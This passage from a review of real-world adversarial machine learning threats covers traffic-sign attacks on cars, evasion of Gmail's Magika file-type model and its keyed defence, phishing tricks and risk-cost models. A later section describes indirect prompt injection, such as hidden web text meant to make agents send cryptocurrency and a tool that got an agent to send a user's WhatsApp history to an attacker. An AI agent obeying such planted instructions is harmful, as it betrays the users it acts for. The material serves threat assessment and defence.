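| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

Success against the detectors rose by 17 to 21 points, while the share of stop signs the car ran rose from zero to about 70% on average. So the original attacks were harmless in this test only because nobody had designed them to work against the whole car.

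The zeros also depend on the car's settings. When the simulated car braked more gently at 35 miles per hour, the original attack on YOLO v5 made it run the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A published attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs, even before the redesign. Each condition had only ten runs, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

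### Commercial cars that remember signs

Several members of the same team later tested real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they used transfer attacks. They computed these attacks on two publicly available detectors, using three published methods for hiding signs on each.

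Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers tried each combination three times. In 28 of the 30, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving stop-sign recognition in the same car, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in every trial.

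One reason may be that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work continuously until the car has passed, while an attack that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once.

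If an attack succeeds with probability $x$ in each of $m$ separate periods, and the car remembers a sign it detects in any one of them, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and five periods, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign 97% of the time, although both attacks have the same 50% success rate against the detector.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used a version of this calculation that allows for different success rates at different distances. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the three hiding attacks succeeded on average 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of the time. Accounting for memory reduced these rates to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. For transfer attacks, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. By the same calculation, a transfer attack would make a fake stop sign appear to the car 64.2% of the time.

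Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that doesn't remember stop signs also recognised the sign in every test, and the car that two of the attacks fooled does remember them. The formula also assumes that success in one period is independent of success in the next. But the real attacks worked either every time or never, which suggests that success depended on the particular pattern and the car's software.

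The slow test speed also made it harder to hide the sign. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. If an attack has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives a success rate of about 0.7% at the test speed and 44% at the higher one. The low success rate in the car park may therefore understate the danger on a road.

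Fake signs have worked much better against real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate on two commercial vehicles, with ten drives for each scenario. An attack counted as successful if a false speed limit or children-crossing sign appeared on the car's display. Any harm would depend on how the car or driver then responded.

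### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's malware scanner

In the driving studies, other parts of the system often made up for the detector's mistakes. But a model can also be the weak point that lets an attacker avoid a stronger defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in Gmail.

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks an attachment for known malware, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Gmail identifies the type partly with a neural network called Magika. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't good at finding malicious PDFs. An attacker can then avoid the difficult task of fooling the PDF scanner.

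Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so anyone had white-box access to the model, which is usually an unrealistic assumption. Magika also reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, so a few changes in the right places can have a big effect.

Nasr and colleagues started with a feature-space style of test, in which they could change any byte that Magika reads. Changing five bytes was enough to make it misidentify 90% of the files. They then tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Office documents and ZIP archives, and allowed only changes that kept the file valid. Changing 13 bytes was enough for 90% success, and every attack succeeded if they could change more. Having to produce a working file therefore made the attack only slightly harder.

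The 90% figure measures how often Magika chose the wrong file type, not how often malware reached an inbox. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the complete system with one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to another account they controlled. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise, and also had to get past older tools for identifying file types.

Gmail's rules about file names were another obstacle. A file whose name ended in .pdf seemed to go straight to the PDF scanner however Magika classified it, so the researchers had to remove the ending. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might need help to open it or might become suspicious. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked in the files from their demonstration, but they did not confirm this for every file in the larger test.

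Even with these limits, the study gives much better evidence of a real threat than a success rate on a standard dataset would. Nasr and colleagues started from a system that people use and identified a mistake that would help an attacker. They checked that the attacker could get the model, kept the altered files valid and, with Google's permission, tried the attack on the complete system. This exposed obstacles, such as the file-name rules, that a test of Magika alone would have missed.

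### The defence that Google deployed

Nasr and colleagues then tried to make the published model less useful to attackers. They first kept it public but used a private version, retrained from a different random start. With ten changed bytes, attacks computed on one such model fooled another 35% of the time. But training several models and looking for changes that fooled all of them brought the success rate close to that of a white-box attack. Using a different network design, or having the private model read different parts of the file, also failed against attackers who could train enough models.

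Adversarial training had a different problem. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Even a small drop would affect many people because Gmail handles so many attachments. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

The method they chose scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. One round mixes the bytes enough that changes computed with one key rarely work with another, but leaves enough structure for the network to learn from. More rounds made the network much less accurate. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

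In the test, the attacker knew the method but not the key, and trained 512 substitute models with different keys. Even so, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that the original attacks no longer work there.

This improves robustness against transfer attacks from the published model, which is all the researchers claim. Malware authors have no particular reason to keep their changes small, and changing many bytes at random can still fool the network. Someone who obtained the key and the private model could attack it directly, and an attacker without them could search for changes that fool it by sending many files and observing the results. The key is also harder to replace than a password, because replacing it means retraining the network on files scrambled with the new key.

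## What attackers are seen to do, and how to estimate the threat

The researchers who got malware past Gmail had Google's permission. We can't tell from their attack how often criminals try the same thing, or whether criminals have easier ways to get what they want. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared what researchers study with what companies see. The team included staff from Meta and the security company Norton.

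One review covered 88 papers on attacks and defences, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of them, 89% tested only neural networks, although companies often keep their data in tables and may use other kinds of model. Images were the subject of 63%, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, and 27% didn't mention costs. Even basic terms varied, with a "white-box" attacker having the training data in some papers but not in others.

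### Spam on Facebook

Many papers on evading spam filters assume that a single classifier reads each post and that the spammer sees its decision. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's system differs. It has four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It also stops attacks that learn by sending many queries in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether the user obtained the account or login legitimately.
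3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast or contacting an odd set of people.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, with the kind of classifier that most papers attack.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. The same post can get different responses at different times. This makes it hard for spammers to learn from failed attempts.

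Spammers earn very little from each post, so they need to post a lot, which the first three layers are good at detecting. A spammer who posted rarely and behaved like an ordinary user would be harder to catch, but would probably earn too little to justify the work. This reasoning doesn't cover people with other motives, such as someone who wants to harass one person and may need only one post to get through. The case study explains why fooling a classifier isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well the whole system works, because it gives no figures for how much spam the system misses.

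### What phishing pages do

Apruzzese and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to look for things like copied logos and login forms, and gives each web page a score. If the score is uncertain, a person examines the page. In July 2022, 9,174 of the pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted websites received uncertain scores.

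Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages before they had 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the pages they rejected were just unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used more than one. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). Another 16 pages left out the company's name, and six disguised words related to logging in, as in "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

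None of this requires gradients, but Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't rule out that attackers used them. A blurred logo looks the same whether the attacker guessed that blurring would help or used gradients to work it out.

The choice of pages is a bigger problem, because if an attack had worked perfectly, the detector would have confidently passed the page as harmless and nobody would have examined it. PGD tries to maximize the model's loss, so when it succeeds, the model would often be confidently wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that real phishers use simple tricks, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they use only those.

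### How much work an attack takes

A 2021 contest provided rare evidence of how much effort successful attacks take. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had 42 days to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's estimate of the probability that a page was phishing, and had to bring it below 0.1. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organizers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

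| Place | Queries | Last submission | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 42 | Two people with extensive knowledge of web pages |
| Second | 343 | Day 41 | First submission on day 31 |
| Third | 608 | Day 12 | One person |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated, with little human work |

By the usual measure in research papers, the winners' attack took the least effort. But they may have spent up to 84 person-days on it, compared with at most 12 for the contestant in third place. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference, though their figures give sevenfold. Nobody recorded the hours each team worked, so the true gap could be much smaller.

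The winners said they had considered copying the detectors' behaviour with a model of their own, an automated method that takes many queries. They chose a more laborious method because the rules rewarded using few queries. A criminal's choice would depend on the target. The winners' method is worth the extra work against a detector that blocks an account after 500 queries, but copying makes more sense if the attacker can query freely.

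Expertise also mattered more than sophisticated algorithms in a 2020 malware contest. Contestants first built detectors. The best one, which included a layer for noticing repeated queries, stopped 77% of the malware that attackers later submitted. In the attack stage, the winners hid each malicious program inside another program, and all 50 of their samples got past every detector.

### Do most organisations need robust models?

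If attackers can succeed with simple tricks, a company may gain more by blocking those tricks than by training a model to withstand PGD. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for robust models. The first version of the paper, circulated in 2023, includes a simple model of when robustness is worthwhile.

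Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A-z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks have no effect on the robust one. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when

$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-A)+p}_{\text{ordinary model's errors}}=\underbrace{1-A+z}_{\text{robust model's errors}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=pA$$

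If the standard model is 95% accurate and attackers target 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. That allows a loss of at most 0.95 points, even if training the robust model costs nothing extra.

The assumptions about attacks favor the robust model. For the ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Eykholt and colleagues used to test query detectors, the formula gives a break-even point of 11.2% of inputs attacked. The earlier calculation gave 17.5% because it included the robust network's errors on about half of the attacked images.

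The assumption about costs works the other way. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, solving the same equation gives

$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

At $k=10$, the robust model in the example can lose 8.7 points, so 86.3% accuracy is enough, and at $k=100$, 47.3% is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs of attacks and ordinary errors can differ by orders of magnitude. For instance, a bank can often recover a loan it granted by mistake to an honest customer, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. The cost model therefore supports a general recommendation against robustness only if attacks are rare and not much more harmful than ordinary errors.

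Raff and colleagues also say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. That seems high for the standard method. Training against ten-step PGD needs about 11 gradient computations per update instead of one, so the same number of updates should take roughly 11 times as much computation.

They then use their own judgement to rate how realistic different kinds of attack are. They consider evasion by outsiders realistic, and they think existing methods can mostly solve the problem of stolen models or private data. They call poisoning unrealistic and attacks with full knowledge of the model impractical. These last two ratings now look doubtful, because buying expired web addresses made poisoning cheap and Gmail was using a model that anyone could download.

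Their eight case studies support the narrower point that many attacks have remedies outside machine learning. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition check and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have made this much harder. In another, researchers copied a translation model by querying it, but only for one pair of languages. Copying every pair in a service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, so building a new model may be easier.

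The exception was the antivirus product Cylance, whose detector researchers bypassed by adding text associated with harmless programs to malicious files. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so Raff and colleagues think a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They suggest that everyone else include robustness in long-term plans, because attacks on models will become more attractive as companies fix weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

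### Few recorded incidents

In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports by searching for "evasion" and six by searching for "adversarial machine learning".

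An attack appears in the database only if someone notices it, recognises that it targeted a model and reports it, so a low count doesn't show that such attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose victims notice 20% of attacks, recognise the cause in 10% of those and report 10% of the ones they recognise. Then 1,000 attacks would lead to only two reports.

The phishing study gives direct evidence of under-reporting. It found 100 probable evasion attempts in half of one company's uncertain pages from one month, far more than the database searches found across all companies and years. The searches would also have missed any report that described an attack in different terms.

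A lack of evidence for an attack means more when someone has looked where it would leave traces, as Carlini and colleagues did for poisoning through expired web addresses. Large-scale attacks are also hard to hide. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them widely.

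Someone who attacks a single target doesn't need such a tool and might never be noticed. The argument also depends on engineering staying expensive, so an incident count from 2022 is weak evidence about a year when software can do much of it.

### Attacks on AI agents in 2026

More recent evidence concerns AI agents, which read web pages and messages and can act on a user's behalf. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. The attacker needs only a web page or document that the agent might open, not gradients or access to the model.

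Attackers now appear to be using indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Hidden text on a website is evidence of an attempted attack, but doesn't show whether any agent sent a payment.

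According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, about half of those detections could be mistakes. A constant rate of false alarms wouldn't explain the increase, but a change to the detector or to Check Point's mix of customers might. The figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

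Demonstrations by researchers show that AI agents have serious weaknesses, but they are not evidence that criminals exploit those weaknesses. In April 2025, Invariant Labs built a tool for agents that supposedly provided a random fact each day. After a while, the tool changed its own description to include instructions that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. The user had already approved the real WhatsApp tool, so asking for approval gave little protection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

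### When software writes the attack

AI agents can also do the attacker's work. AutoAdvExBench, a study by Carlini and colleagues, shows that agents built on older models struggled more with messy code than with the idea of the attack. The best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 of them, and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, often because the agents called functions that didn't exist in that version.

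The attempts were already very cheap, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costing an average of $0.51 per defence. The paper gives Claude's success rate on real defences as 13% in one place and 17% in another, so each broken defence cost about $3 or $4, not counting the computer that ran the attacks. Success meant cutting the defended model's accuracy to less than half its original value, a lower standard than a researcher would use to call a defence broken.

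Later agents have gone further. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with full access to open-weight language models wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, mostly by recombining known ideas. SmarterArticles reports that one developer used AI to write an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers in less than a week. Berlin expected the need for this kind of engineering to hold attackers back.

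Ordinary hacking is getting cheaper too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. However, the test was run with safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra starting access. Cheaper hacking can make it easier to steal a model and attack it with full knowledge, but it can also give criminals more ways to reach their goal without fooling a model.

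### From a success rate to an expected loss

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that threat models include costs for both sides. An attacker weighs the likely gain against the cost of attacking, and this determines how likely an attack is. The defender combines that likelihood with the possible damage to decide whether a defence is worth its cost.

One way to put numbers on this is to treat an attack as a chain in which every step has to go the attacker's way:

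$$\text{expected loss}=N\times a\times\big[1-(1-s\,m)^n\big]\times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who try in a year, and $a$ is the share of them who get access to the system. Each person with access makes $n$ attempts. An attempt fools the model with probability $s$ under real constraints, and later checks miss a share $m$ of the attempts that fool it. Each successful attacker causes a loss $L$. The part in square brackets is the formula for repeated attempts from the language model tests.

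The figures in this example are invented. An attack fools the model 90% of the time in the laboratory, but only 30% of the time when the attacker has to produce a working file and can't see the model's parameters. Later checks miss a tenth of the files that fool the model, so each attempt has a 3% chance (0.30 × 0.10) of getting past both the model and the checks.

If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the attacker after five attempts, the chance is 14%. Suppose that 50 people try each year, 40% of them get access, and each success costs the company $20,000. The table also shows what happens if a more robust model halves the chance of fooling it, from 30% to 15%.

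| | Chance of success per attacker | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 100 attempts | 95% | $381,000 |
| More robust model, 100 attempts | 78% | $312,000 |
| Ordinary model, ban after five attempts | 14% | $57,000 |
| More robust model, ban after five attempts | 7% | $29,000 |

The ban saves the company far more than the robust model does. Without a ban, the robust model makes little difference because a persistent attacker will probably get through anyway. With a ban, the robust model halves the remaining loss, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than about $28,000 a year, including the cost of any extra mistakes on ordinary files. But a ban only works if the attacker can't return with another account. With 20 accounts, the attacker gets 100 attempts again.

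Using the laboratory figure of 90% directly would overestimate the chance of success on the first attempt, which is really 3%. If a system allows unlimited attempts, the chance that one eventually succeeds is higher, so relying on the 3% alone would underestimate the threat.

The loss from an attack also depends on who bears it. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a commercial detector. If the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains that amount and the customer loses it, but the company that sold the detector may lose almost nothing under its contract. The seller may therefore see little reason to pay for a defence that would be well worth the money to its customers.

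### Why the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is only correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, and testers often measure them separately. In the example, a tester might find that the model misses 30% of attacks and the later checks miss 10%. These two figures don't determine how many attacks get past both. The share is zero if the model and the checks never miss the same attack. It is 10% if the checks only miss attacks that also fool the model, which could happen if they use a similar model with the same weaknesses. In that case, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 41% instead of 14%.

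Changing a file to fool a model can make the file easier for other checks to catch. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern that people can wear on a hat to avoid facial recognition. The pattern may defeat the software, but it could also draw a guard's attention.

Repeated attempts usually aren't independent, as the all-or-nothing results on commercial cars suggest. If 3% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have one that never does, 100 attempts are no better than one.

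The number of attackers depends on everything else in the chain. With a ban in place, each attacker has a 14% chance of success. If a success earns $20,000, each attacker gains about $2,800 on average. An attack that costs $5,000 to prepare isn't worthwhile, so a company might see no attempts for years. If AI agents reduce the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the model and its robust accuracy haven't changed, so past incidents can be a poor guide to future attacks. A better defence can also push attackers towards another weakness, and then the company saves less than the formula predicts.

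Since most of these figures are guesses, it helps to use ranges. If the chance of fooling the model is between 10% and 60%, and later checks miss between 3% and 30% of attacks that do, each attempt has a 0.3% to 18% chance of success. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.5% to 63%. A company with such a wide range would learn more from testing its later checks than from measuring robust accuracy more precisely.

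### FRAME's risk scores

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) tried to automate this kind of assessment with *FRAME*. A system's owner fills in a questionnaire about how the system works, what a particular attacker could do and how harmful different failures would be. FRAME then scores a list of attacks from 0 to 10 and ranks them.

For each attack, it multiplies the answers about the conditions the attack needs, such as the ability to change training data. It rescales the result to get a feasibility score, then multiplies that by success rates from published papers on similar systems. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks and combines the two into a likelihood $L$. The final score is

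$$S=\min(10\times L\times I,\;10)$$

where $I$ is the impact of the attack. The paper says that $I$ should rise with the severity of the harm, but the printed formula multiplies terms of the form (1 − severity), so it falls instead. A harm with a severity of 0.9 gets an impact of 0.1. Subtracting the product from 1 would give the behaviour that Shapira and colleagues describe, so this may be a printing error.

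FRAME covers access, success and impact, but has no separate term for how often attackers try. In the example above, the number of attempts changed the expected loss almost sevenfold. FRAME also leaves out how many queries the attacker can make, which the experts who evaluated it suggested adding. Feasibility is rescaled relative to the other attacks on the list, so the easiest attack gets the highest possible value even if it is difficult in absolute terms. The scores therefore only rank the attacks, and a score of 6 can't be read as a 60% probability.

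A language model extracted the success rates from papers, more than half of which were about computer vision. In a manual check of 50 of its records, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Problems in the original studies also affect the success rates. An attack that succeeded because a defence was badly tested, or because the attacker could give a file features that no real file could have, may therefore raise the score of a similar attack on a working system.

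FRAME can also update its scores after a company adopts a defence. In Shapira and colleagues' example, an attack with a score of 6.0 succeeds 30% of the time against an adversarially trained model, so they multiply 6.0 by 0.3 to get 1.8. But the original score already includes a success rate, so this counts success twice. If the attack succeeded 50% of the time before the defence, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3/0.5, or 3.6.

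FRAME was tested on six real systems, including a shopping site's tool for ranking customer reviews. The systems' developers and a group of three experts largely agreed with FRAME's rankings, and the experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10. They had already seen FRAME's output, which may have influenced their ratings. Nobody compared the rankings with attacks that had happened. FRAME may still help a company decide what to examine first, especially if nobody there knows the field.

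### Possible, more likely or common

One success on the complete system is enough to show that an attack is possible, provided the altered input still does what the attacker needs. The Gmail attack and the WhatsApp demonstration both meet this standard. A high success rate on thousands of CIFAR-10 images doesn't show that an attack on a real product is possible.

Comparing two defences requires testing both under the same conditions, with equally careful tuning and attacks adapted to each. The results can justify choosing one defence over the other even if the test is unrealistic, as long as the same defence would do better in real use. FRAME's rankings are also comparisons, but they depend partly on judgement.

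Measuring how common attacks are requires a count of attacks and a count of all inputs, including harmless ones. Benchmarks can't provide either, because researchers decide how many attacks to run. Check Point's figure is the right kind because it is a share of prompts, although its accuracy depends on the detector. The phishing study includes real attacks but leaves out the pages that the detector confidently passed.

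To avoid this gap, Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of all the model's decisions. If attacks made up 1% of inputs, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A company that finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1%, assuming its staff would recognise an attack. For the model with 95% accuracy, that would justify rejecting a robust replacement that loses more than one percentage point of accuracy, if all mistakes are equally harmful. The sample would almost certainly miss an attacker who tries once a year, even if that one attempt could do great damage.
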